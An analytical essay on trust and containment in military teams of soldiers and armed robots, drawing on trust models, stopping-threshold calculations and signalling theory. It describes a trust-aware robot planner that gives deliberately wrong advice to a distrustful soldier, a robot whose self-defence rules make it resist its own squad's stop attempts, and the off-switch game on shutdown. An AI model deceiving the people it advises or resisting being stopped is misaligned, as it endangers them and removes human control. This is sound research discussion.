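# Trust, Threat and Containment in Military Teams of Humans and Armed or Autonomous Machines

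## Armed machines as members of military teams

An armed machine is an uncrewed vehicle, aircraft, boat or gun system that carries a weapon, whether a person or software controls it. Armed forces have used some kinds for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. Since about 2022, such machines have worked closer to ordinary soldiers. In Ukraine, ground robots now carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and fight. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that they ran more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. An armed machine can hit its own side, and the soldiers around it must judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to keep working beside it or stop it.

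In a hypothetical case, an infantry squad advances along a village street behind a tracked robot with a machine gun. One soldier steers the robot and fires the gun from a handset. The squad expects trouble from a house on the right, but the turret turns left until the barrel points at a garden wall where two of the squad are kneeling. No one knows why the gun moved, though it has not yet hurt anyone.

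Up to that moment the soldiers trusted the robot, meaning they were willing to depend on it although it could fail or do harm. Their trust was calibrated if it matched how the robot actually performs on streets like this one. Overreliance is depending on a machine more than its performance warrants, and disuse is leaving it behind when it would have helped. The turning barrel is a threat, meaning evidence that a member of the team may be about to harm its own side. The harm here would be friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces. Reassurance is any behaviour, signal or information that lowers the squad's estimate of the danger. A lamp showing that the gun is locked might reassure them, or the operator shouting that he is following a drone.

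Containment covers all the limits on what the robot can do if the fear proves right, including where it may drive, when its gun can fire and who can stop it. Immobilisation requires separate functions to stop the tracks and lock the gun, since the robot can still shoot when it can't move and can still run somebody over when its gun is locked. The safe state is the condition the machine is designed to enter when someone stops it or it loses contact, such as engine idle and weapon locked. The command response is what the squad leader orders and how the machine reacts. A team is stable if, in the hours after a fault, a false alarm or a lost link, it returns to a suitable level of reliance on the robot without harm and without abandoning the machine.

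Something similar happened to the US Army with SWORDS, a small tracked robot that carried a machine gun under remote control. Gizmodo reported that Kevin Fahey, the official in charge of the Army's ground combat systems, described a gun that "started moving when it was not intended to move". He said that no gun had fired by itself, but that everyone lost confidence in the robot anyway. The manufacturer called the story that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq "an urban legend". According to the article *Gun-toting robots*, soldiers had orders to keep the three robots that reached Iraq in 2007 in fixed positions behind sandbags, partly because of "involuntary movements". This crude form of containment gave up most of the benefit of a mobile robot.

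### Forms of control

The robot in the village street is remotely operated, meaning that a person who is not on board actively controls it. For weapons with more autonomy, definitions usually come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets and time the shot if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

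Under supervised autonomy, a machine operates on its own while a person watches. The department's definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button alone is not enough. If a gun needs one second to fire and its supervisor needs four seconds to understand what it is doing, the supervisor does not meet that standard.

Where no one watches continuously, people have to set the limits beforehand. American policy requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request more operator input. These limits can become unclear in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier.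 The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person still chose the targets. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the policy directive within 90 days, so its wording may change, but the difficulty of judging such cases will remain.

These labels fit individual functions better than whole machines. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* describes the DevDroid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, which a soldier can drive from up to 15 miles away while software takes it over rough ground. UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone* reports that another Ukrainian model used automatic tracking to shoot down a small drone, according to the people who posted the video. Tracking a target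 and choosing one are different tasks, even when the same kind of vision algorithm does both. Paweł Wawrzyński, a Polish AI researcher, told the technology site Spider's Web that to track, a program searches each new video frame for the thing a person has already pointed out, whereas to choose, it must search the whole picture for anything that fits a pattern.

Policy can also give a machine less autonomy than its technology allows. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and the company has marketed them as needing only a supervisor. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Soldiers standing nearby cannot see how much a machine is doing on its own, because a turret looks the same whether it swings because the operator pushed a stick or because software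 has found something.

### Where the danger comes from

The right remedy depends on why the gun is turning. If a broken wire or a coding error moves the turret without a command, cutting power to the gun solves the problem. In a case of mistaken identification, every part works, but the software has mistaken two kneeling soldiers for the enemy. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) treats recognizing friendly troops as critical for this reason, and suggests giving robots the same tracking data that shows soldiers where their own side is. The survey also points out that satellite positioning works badly inside buildings. A robot that misjudges its own position will also misjudge where everyone else is relative to it.

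Operator error in an infantry unit stems from divided attention. The person controlling the robots is probably a soldier on foot who, as Young and Kott put it, still has to fight as a member of the platoon. Buildings and mountains also break radio links. Young and Kott wanted robots that could carry on alone when communications failed, but such a robot cannot receive an order to stop while the link is down. An enemy who jams the link, feeds the machine false signals or breaks into its software can imitate any of the other failures. If jamming alone is enough to lock the gun, he can also exploit that safety measure to disarm the robot whenever he likes.

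The hardest case is a machine that works correctly but is given a bad order. Suppose the squad leader orders fire on the garden wall, not knowing that two of his own men have moved there, and the robot obeys accurately. Making the robot more reliable does not prevent this harm, and may make it more certain. Spider's Web describes a related chain of events, in which a program processes out-of-date data exactly as instructed, labels an object wrongly and leads a person towards a disastrous decision.

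The Department of Defense's definition of failure covers an "actual or perceived" loss of function, so a false alarm counts too. Reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A robot that locked its gun at every doubt would be safe to stand beside but of little use in a fight, and the department expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

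The dangerous member can also be human. An operator may mistake his own side for the enemy, or a frightened or disloyal soldier may turn the robot's gun on the squad. Measures against one danger can increase another. If every soldier carries a stop switch, any of them can halt a faulty robot or a reckless operator, but can also disarm the squad in the middle of an attack. Machines can already receive some evidence about the people around them. Young and Kott describe Birddog, a control set mounted on a rifle. Its motion sensor and switches on the safety catch and trigger let a robot infer what the soldier is doing. Young and Kott presented Birddog as a way to give commands with little effort, but the same data could in principle warn a robot that a soldier has a rifle ready to fire and pointed in the wrong direction.

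### Machines in service and on trial in late 2026

Armed ground vehicles fight regularly in Ukraine, mostly under remote control. In November 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported an assault by robots alone, which Russian drones defeated. Armies elsewhere have moved more slowly. Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand* notes a lack of successful purchasing programmes. The United States has cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle while taking delivery of many smaller robots, according to Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*.

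US trials of light machines continue. El Español's *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro* (2026) reports that a Bradley infantry fighting vehicle carried five FireAnt robots, each weighing about 27 kilograms, in the exercise Pegasus Charge 3. One version of the robot holds an explosive charge for use against armour. In an earlier evaluation, a squad-sized unit ran ten FireAnts. The robots coordinate with each other while people direct the group. US forces are also testing the four-legged CODiAQ, which walks by itself while one operator controls it from a handset, according to 24 Канал's *Від розвідки до вогню*.

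Uncrewed aircraft are far more common than armed ground robots, and they use every form of control. Wawrzyński calls remote control by an operator the standard for now. Some attack drones add software for the last seconds of flight. Germany is paying for 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike drones with a program that follows and hits a moving target, though a person may well have picked out the target earlier. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. Full autonomy for a narrow task dates back at least to the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy could already seek out and destroy enemy radars.

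At sea, Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with explosive drone boats since 2022, and Just Security lists an American project for autonomous armed jet skis, Project Whiplash, as still in development. Automatic air defence guns and missiles, such as the Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot missile, are the oldest class in service and the one where supervised autonomy is routine. An incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. American policy therefore exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed craft, and target objects rather than people. Such a weapon can still endanger its own side, because the objects it fires at could include a friendly aircraft with people aboard.

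Much of what the public sees of these machines comes from demonstrations, which are a poor guide to what is in use. The Department of Defense defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit. The records included tenders for humanoid robots, though the journalists could not tell whether anyone had filled them. They also included a 2025 study of six "combat robots" clearing a building alongside troops, with equipment that its researchers expected within five to ten years.

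There is more footage of armed four-legged robots, which Chinese state media have shown running beside soldiers in exercises. Spider's Web points out that film of a robot with a rifle on its back does not show who decides when the rifle fires, and the security researcher Jacek Raubo told the site that such displays also serve as psychological operations. Combat footage from Ukraine calls for some of the same caution because it usually comes from the unit that operated the robot, which has little reason to publish footage of the machine aiming at its own soldiers.

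### Teammate or tool

Military planners often call these machines teammates. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an American ambition to use intelligent machines "not only as tools that facilitate human action but as trusted partners". The Pentagon wants machines that adapt to the state of their human teammates, anticipate their abilities and intentions, and cope with unfamiliar situations. Konaev and colleagues judged that the systems of 2021 were still largely tools.

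The argument for calling an armed robot a "tool" is that it can't be held responsible for what it hits, and the Pentagon's own principles leave that responsibility with people. Calling it a "teammate" may lead soldiers to credit it with loyalty or common sense that it lacks, and so to rely on it too much. It may also draw attention away from the operator, the maker and the officer who sent it. The argument for "teammate" is that soldiers have to behave differently around such a robot than around a rifle, which does nothing until someone picks it up. If a robot chooses its own path or tracks its own targets, soldiers have to predict what it will do, and it may need to predict what they will do.

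Trust means something different for a tool than for a teammate. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do specified tasks. This definition suits a tool, and test records can largely justify that kind of trust. Trusting a human teammate also means expecting him to notice where the others are, hold his fire when unsure, and disobey an order to shoot his friends. A failure rate measured on a test range cannot establish whether a machine would do the same in an untested situation.

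With most armed machines in use today, a person steers the robot and fires its gun from miles away, so the squad's trust in the robot is mostly trust in that person and in the radio link, plus ordinary trust in the hardware. Whether the machine is a teammate starts to matter when software takes over a function that can hurt someone. It matters more for aiming than for driving, and most for choosing what to shoot.

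### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the squad's whole problem. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how likely a fault must be before stopping the robot is worth losing its gun, but they cannot establish how likely a fault is. Design rules state what a government or an engineer requires, such as a clear procedure for switching off a function, but they do not show whether a tired soldier can carry out that procedure under fire.

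Laboratory experiments are the best way to find causes, because researchers can give one group a faulty robot and another a sound one, then compare the groups. But participants usually face no real weapon, and researchers may measure trust by a questionnaire score in one study, obedience to the machine's advice in another and brain activity in a third. These measures can give conflicting results. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 25 percent of Americans, and an earlier study of attitudes to robots in which the Americans were the most positive group.

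Army trials put real soldiers beside real weapons, but in small numbers and under range safety rules that remove much of the danger under study. Surveys reach more soldiers, though many have never worked with an armed robot, so many of the answers reflect expectations rather than experience. Accident investigators have logs and witnesses that no one else can access and can reconstruct a disaster second by second, but they seldom know how many times the same weapon, with the same flaw, did no harm. Only systems in service provide large numbers and a real enemy, but their records are the poorest. Even for the three SWORDS robots in Iraq, an Army official and the manufacturer gave the public opposite accounts.

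## Models of when to trust a machine and when to stop it

The squad in the village street must decide whether to keep working beside its robot and whether to stop it now that the barrel has turned. Theories of trust mostly address the first decision. For the second, the squad also needs to estimate how likely harm is and judge how bad each possible mistake would be.

### What trust rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) presents an influential theory from research on ordinary workplaces. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Trust has three grounds: ability, which is skill at the task; benevolence, which is goodwill towards the person who trusts; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that this person accepts. An excellent gunner who hates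 his squad has ability without benevolence, and his skill gives his comrades more reason to fear him.

Trusting a machine carries no risk until a person acts on that trust. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the danger they see in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. A squad might therefore walk beside a robot on an open road but refuse to enter a courtyard with it, even though the squad trusts the robot no less. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots in dangerous places. The trust a team needs changes during a mission, and a team that has too little can build more or reduce the amount it needs, for instance by taking more direct control of the robot.

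Containment works in the second way, but Mayer and colleagues argue that strict controls can keep trust from growing, because people attribute good behaviour to the controls. While the SWORDS robots in Iraq sat behind sandbags, nobody could learn from their behaviour whether they were safe to walk beside.

The idea of benevolence is awkward to apply to a tracked robot with a machine gun. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) replaces the three grounds with performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. A soldier who knows only that the gun has worked as expected for a month has evidence of performance. If he also knows that the turret motor has no power unless the operator holds down a switch, he understands part of the process and can reason about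 what the robot would do on a street where it has never been.

Lee and See are mainly concerned with calibration, meaning how well people's trust in a machine matches what it can do. They cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who trusted the automated navigation too much and, after it failed, let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

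A squad can trust a machine the right amount on average and still trust it too much or too little when it matters. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. If a robot drives well but identifies people badly, a soldier who trusts the whole machine moderately will monitor its driving too much and its identification of people too little. They use "resolution" for how finely trust separates good performance from bad. A soldier whose trust has poor resolution will trust a gun that fails once a week about as much as one that fails once a year.

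### Trust as a running estimate

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) represents a person's trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes after every success or failure. It uses a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape depends on two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Each success adds *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds *w*_f to β. Predicted trust is the average of the curve, α/(α + β).

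Suppose a soldier has no opinion about a new robot, so α and β both start at 1 and trust starts at 0.5. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. After 18 successes and 2 failures, α is 19, β is 3, and trust is 19/22, or 0.86. One more failure would lower trust to 19/23, or 0.83, while one more success would raise it to 20/23, or 0.87. The failure would move trust about six times as far as the success, although both carry the same weight, because a soldier who already expects success learns little from another one.

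The totals also make trust change less with each new outcome as the record grows. After 180 successes and 20 failures, another failure lowers trust by less than half a percentage point. This is sensible if the robot's ability stays constant, which Guo and Yang list among their model's assumptions. If a shell splinter or a software update has changed the robot since yesterday, the long record is out of date and makes the estimate dangerously slow to adjust.

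When the model was fitted to real people, failures affected trust more than successes did for most of them. Earlier and later experiments also suggest this. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a later experiment, a success raised average trust by 11 points out of 100 and the next failure cut it by almost 20. Lee and See report that trust tends to follow a machine's worst behaviour, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, because people can learn to work around the constant one.

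Weighting failures more heavily than successes keeps trust below the robot's actual reliability, however much experience accumulates. If a robot succeeds with probability *r*, trust in the model eventually settles at *rw*ₛ/(*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f), where *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the weights given to a success and a failure. With equal weights, this is simply *r*. If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, a ratio that Guo and Yang use in one illustration, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.78. That figure underestimates the robot's reliability. It may still be a prudent guide to action, since a failure by an armed robot can do far more harm than a success does good, but it then mixes how likely a failure is with how bad it would be.

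Trust can still rise overall when failures weigh more than successes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success, yet total losses of trust were only 13% of total gains when the robot was 90% reliable. The paper attributes this to how rarely the robot failed. But at 30% reliability, when failures should have outnumbered successes, losses were still only 53% of gains, so something else in the simulation was probably restoring trust.

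Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After ten trials of training, and with a new trust rating every tenth trial, the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The error rose to 0.085 when ratings came every 25 trials. Soldiers in contact with an enemy would give no ratings, so predictions in the field would probably be worse.

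The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang called those who followed it "Bayesian decision makers". The trust of "oscillators" rose and fell in ways the model could not predict, and "disbelievers", four of the 39 people, almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. A squad's average could easily hide one disbeliever, who may be the first to reach for the stop switch. Soldiers also influence each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams by letting each person revise their trust after hearing how much a teammate trusts the robot, assuming that teammates report honestly. One soldier's story about a swinging turret can then lower the trust of others who never saw it.

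The model's simplest assumption, that every outcome is either a success or a failure, causes the most trouble for armed machines. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people watch videos of a robot moving objects and bet on whether it would succeed. Freezing and fumbling hurt its perceived reliability more than picking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place, which some viewers took for success. With an armed robot, freezing is often safer than picking the wrong target, which can be deadly. Soldiers may well judge an armed robot differently from a harmless arm on a screen, but a model that gives every failure the same weight cannot distinguish freezing from picking the wrong target.

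### Robots that take trust into account

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can use the estimate to choose its actions. The usual tool is a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a set of situations, the actions possible in each, the probability of each result, and its reward. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the actions with the highest expected total reward. In a trust-aware version, each situation includes the person's level of trust.

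Early work used household tasks. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared a table while a person watched and could step in, for example when it reached for a wine glass. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot could collect an object by itself or ask its supervisor for help. Teams performed better with a plan that took trust into account than with the best plan that ignored it, and asking for help with difficult objects could raise trust.

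Researchers at the University of Michigan moved the problem to a military setting. A soldier searches a town one house at a time. Before each house, a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first, which protects the soldier but takes time, and the soldier decides. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment, in which 45 people each searched 100 houses in a computer game and rated their trust after every house. The program treated each person's trust as the probability that they would follow its advice. Its typical error in predicting trust was 0.127, and the same three types of people appeared. The disbelievers had started with lower expectations of automation than the others.

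Such planning can endanger a soldier. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a similar search in which a soldier chose whether to wear heavy protective gear. They assumed that a distrustful soldier tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises. When they rewarded the robot only for the mission's results, its best plan was sometimes to give wrong advice on purpose so that such a soldier would do the right thing. If the program misjudges the soldier and he follows the advice, he could enter a defended house without protection.

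Guo and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the start of the mission. This is in tension with Lee and See's advice, because it rewards the robot for increasing trust whether or not the trust is deserved. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead changed the assumption about people, so that a distrustful person ignores the robot's advice and weighs health and time for himself. They argue that the robot then gains nothing by misleading him, provided that both put the same values on health and time.

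That condition can easily fail. A further simulation, in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), set both the harm from meeting a threat unprotected and the delay from using the armoured robot at 10, and let each party weight the two differently. For one house considered alone, someone who puts 80% of the weight on health should want the armoured robot once the chance of a threat passes 25%, while someone who puts 60% on health should wait until it passes 67%. If the drone reports a 40% chance, both can accept the report and still disagree about whether to use the armoured robot. In the simulation, such mismatches reduced trust in the robot mainly when threats were common.

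One remedy is for the robot to infer the person's values from his choices and adopt them. In the 2023 experiment, 12 engineering students trusted a robot that did this more than two robots with fixed values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 54 students. For 30 of them, the robot began with a good estimate, taken from earlier data, of what such students usually want. Adapting to the individual did not increase their trust, and they said they would be less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on one that did not learn. For the other 24, the robot began with no such estimate. Their average trust was 0.65 with the adapting robot, against 0.42 and 0.45 with the fixed ones, and they followed its advice at about 36 of 40 houses, compared with 28 or 29 for the fixed robots.

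The team's measured performance did not differ significantly between the robots in either group, though with so few people, a real improvement could have gone unnoticed. Adaptation made people trust and obey the robot much more but did not clearly make them safer or faster, so this evidence does not show that their trust was better calibrated. A robot may please a reckless soldier by adopting his values and still get him hurt. The participants in both experiments were students whose worst outcome was losing points in a game.

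These models also count a recommendation as a success only if following it turned out better in that particular house. Suppose one house in ten hides a gunman and the robot wisely recommends sending armour into all of them. The soldier sees one rescue and nine needless delays. In the 2024 simulation, trust could stay low even when robot and human were equally cautious, because when the threat was low, caution usually looked like a mistake afterwards.

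### The stopping threshold

The decision to stop a robot has the same structure as the decision to send in armour. Let *p* be the probability that the robot is about to harm its own side. If the squad stops it and there was no danger, the squad pays a cost *C* in lost time or lost fire support. If the squad lets it continue and the danger was real, the loss is *L*. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of continuing is *pL*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

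*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

In this example, *L* is 100. On a quiet road, where a needless stop means a few minutes' delay, *C* might be 5, and the squad should stop the robot once the probability of harm exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. If the robot is giving covering fire to soldiers in the open, a needless stop could get some of them killed, so *C* might be 40 and the threshold 40/140, or 28.6%. Both thresholds are well below one half, so it can be right to stop a robot that is probably working properly.

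Now the turret turns towards the garden wall. Suppose the chance of a dangerous malfunction was 0.1% before the turn, or odds of 1 to 999, and that such a turn is 100 times more likely when the robot is malfunctioning than when it is not. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 999, a probability of 9.1%.

| Situation | Cost of a needless stop | Loss from a missed danger | Threshold | Probability after the turn | Decision |
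|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 9.1% | Stop |
| Covering fire | 40 | 100 | 28.6% | 9.1% | Do not stop yet |

The same gun movement justifies a stop in one case but not in the other. Two squad leaders may therefore give opposite orders even though they agree completely about the robot. The calculation would be the same if the operator were the suspect, though the harms being weighed might differ.

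A squad that decides not to stop the robot yet can still reduce the danger. If the two soldiers behind the wall can get out of the line of fire, *L* falls and the threshold rises. The squad can also treat the gun and the tracks separately, since stopping each has its own drawbacks. On the quiet road, locking the gun while the robot keeps driving may have almost no drawbacks, so a much weaker suspicion would justify locking it.

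This rule requires the chance that the robot will harm its own side at this moment. That is much smaller than the chance that it will fail at its next task, because most failures, such as a missed turn or an overlooked target, do not endanger the squad. It is also much harder to learn from experience. The Beta model's trust score gives only the chance of failure, which is 14% in the earlier example, where trust is 0.86. That is above the threshold for the quiet road, so a squad that used it in the rule would have to stop the robot before anything suspicious had happened.

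The formula also assumes that stopping a faulty robot loses the squad nothing. If the squad loses its covering fire whether or not the robot was faulty, the thresholds become *C*/*L*, or 5% and 40%, and the decisions in the table stay the same. The formula further assumes that the robot obeys an order to stop. A separate model, the off-switch game, examines that assumption.

### Poor estimates, little time and false warnings

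No one can be sure that the starting probability is 0.1%. With a cue of this strength, the squad should stop the robot on the quiet road if that probability is above about 0.05%, and during covering fire if it is above about 0.4%. The decisions in the table therefore hold for any starting probability between those figures. A commander can make do with a rough estimate, but an error of a factor of ten would change one of the decisions. At 0.01% the squad should let the robot continue in both situations, and at 1% the squad should stop the robot in both.

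Even a rough estimate takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a dangerous fault occurs in fewer than one use in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive uses without one, under conditions like those in combat. Ukraine's ground robots together run that many missions in about four days, but a count of missions does not show how often a gun turned the wrong way and did not fire. The figure of 100 for the strength of the cue is at least as uncertain, because estimating it requires knowing how often healthy turrets make alarming movements.

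Soldiers under fire will not calculate odds, so someone has to do it beforehand. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before a mission on the conditions for changing a robot's level of autonomy, with measurable triggers if the system is to make the change itself. For example, a squad leader could order that during the approach march, anyone who sees the turret turn without explanation should lock the gun. During the assault, they would do so only if the operator also failed to answer.

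Waiting for more evidence is a third option, and its value depends on how soon harm could occur. Suppose one more second of watching would settle whether the robot is faulty. On the quiet road, stopping at once has an expected loss of about 4.5, while waiting has an expected loss of about 9.1 times the chance that a faulty robot fires during that second. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is below about one half. For a gun already pointing at people, a second may be too long. Lee and See suggest giving automation the final authority over some such decisions. An automatic stop would be quicker than a soldier, but its designers would have to choose a threshold from the same uncertain figures.

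A 9.1% chance of a fault means that ten of every eleven such turns come from a robot with nothing wrong with it. Stopping the robot is still worthwhile on the quiet road, because the ten needless stops cause a total loss of 50 and the eleventh prevents a loss of 100. During covering fire, the ten needless stops would cause a loss of 400. A warning can therefore be useful even if most of its alarms are false, and when faults are rare, even a very good cue will produce mostly false alarms.

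The soldiers may still ignore the warning. If they judge it as the Beta model assumes, starting with no opinion and counting each needless stop as a failure, their trust in it after one correct warning and ten false ones is 2/13, or about 15%. If they act on it with a probability equal to their trust, they will ignore most of the warnings they ought to obey on a quiet road.

Giving soldiers better evidence would help more than exhorting them. A second, independent sign that is ten times as likely during a malfunction as during normal operation would raise the probability from 9.1% to about 50%, enough to justify a stop even during covering fire. A reassuring signal from the operator could bring the probability back below both thresholds. Training can also prepare soldiers for false warnings. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots used a display that predicted the paths of other aircraft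 and was sometimes wrong. Knowing that the display was imperfect helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. Similarly, a squad that expects about ten needless stops for each real fault has less reason to start ignoring the warning after three false ones.

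## Models of threat, reassurance and stable groups

After the robot's turret turns towards the garden wall, the squad puts the chance of a dangerous malfunction at 9.1%. Then a lamp on the robot turns green, which is supposed to mean that the gun is locked. The less often the lamp would be green on a robot about to shoot, compared with a safe one, the more it should reassure the squad. If it would be green equally often on both, the squad should keep its estimate at 9.1%.

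### Signals that a dangerous member would not send

Research on trust between states relies on the same reasoning. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A government that needs its bombers for a planned invasion loses more by scrapping them than one that never meant to attack anyone. Either government might promise peace, because a promise doesn't require it to give anything up.

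A lamp controlled by the faulty software gives the squad about as much reassurance as the promise does. Suppose a healthy robot shows green 99% of the time, and a malfunctioning one shows it 95% of the time because the fault has not affected the lamp's code. A green lamp then lowers the squad's estimate of the probability of a malfunction only from 9.1% to 8.8%, still well above the 4.8% at which they should stop the robot on a quiet road.

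Now suppose a steel pin can block the firing mechanism. Hardware with no connection to the software moves the pin, and a flag rises only when the pin is in place. If only one in 1,000 robots about to fire would have the flag up, seeing it lowers the estimated chance that the robot is about to fire to about 0.01%. The software may be as faulty as before and the turret may keep swinging, but the squad has good reason to believe that the gun cannot fire. However, the robot also cannot defend them until someone removes the pin.

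When a machine malfunctions, the value of its signals depends on the wiring. An operator who has turned against the squad, or an enemy who has taken over the software, can choose signals to deceive, so Kydd's argument applies to them directly. A disloyal operator loses nothing by shouting that he is following a drone. If he hands the squad leader the key that arms the gun, he loses his chance to use the gun, while a loyal operator would lose only some time.

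*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, from coercive bargaining. A squad wants its robot to reassure friends and frighten enemies at the same time, but a flag that shows friends the robot's gun is locked also shows this to any enemy who can see it.

When trust is low, it can help to cooperate first on something less important. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a model of Kydd's in which two players choose twice whether to cooperate. A friendly player gets 2 points if both cooperate, 1 for cheating a partner who cooperates, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 for cooperating alone. For a hostile player the first two payoffs are reversed, so cheating a cooperative partner scores highest. In a single round, a friendly player should cooperate only if the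 other is at least 50% likely to be friendly.

With two rounds, a player who sees only a 20% chance that the other is friendly can still find out whether they are, provided the first round is worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If it is worth less, hostile players cooperate at first so that they can cheat when more is at stake. If it is worth more, friendly players find it too risky to cooperate. When the player sees only a 10% chance, the range narrows to 20% to 25%.

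In the laboratory, intermediate stakes helped friendly players recognise each other, but much less than the theory predicts, and many friendly pairs still failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also did more harm than predicted, since in theory players only need to respond to it with a smaller first step.

A squad that tries out a robot on a training range is taking such a first step. An enemy who controls the robot's software could let it work perfectly there and wait until the assault to interfere. A fault such as a loose wire doesn't depend on what is at stake, so even a low-stakes trial can expose it, as long as the trial reproduces the heat or vibration that triggers the fault.

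### When stopping the machine looks like an attack

In a security dilemma, states arm only to protect themselves, but each sees the other's weapons as a threat. Something similar can happen between a squad and a robot with rules for defending itself. Suppose the robot, programmed with enemy soldiers in mind, points its gun at anyone who runs towards it and may fire if that person tampers with it. A soldier from its own squad who runs up to pull the stop switch would look like a saboteur, and a squad that jams the radio link to stop the robot would look like an enemy doing the same. The robot could respond with force just by applying its rules to the wrong person, without needing any fear or will to survive.

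The squad can make the corresponding mistake. Under these rules, a working robot would also keep its barrel on a soldier running to the switch, so this movement is hardly evidence of a fault. His comrades may still take it as a second sign of malfunction and become much surer that the robot is faulty. The soldier is in danger even if the robot is working properly, because it may be about to shoot him.

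People also mistake their own side's defences for an attack, as when an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar in 2003. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) argue in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation when public but lead to conflict when private. If everyone in the squad knows that the robot tracks people who run at it, they can stop it from a distance and will not panic when the barrel moves, but they cannot do this if only the manufacturer knows the rule.

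A state can hardly give up defending itself, but a robot is replaceable, and its designers can build it not to resist when its own side stops it. They must then ensure that it can tell its own side from the enemy, or enemy soldiers could walk up and switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. In the model, the robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

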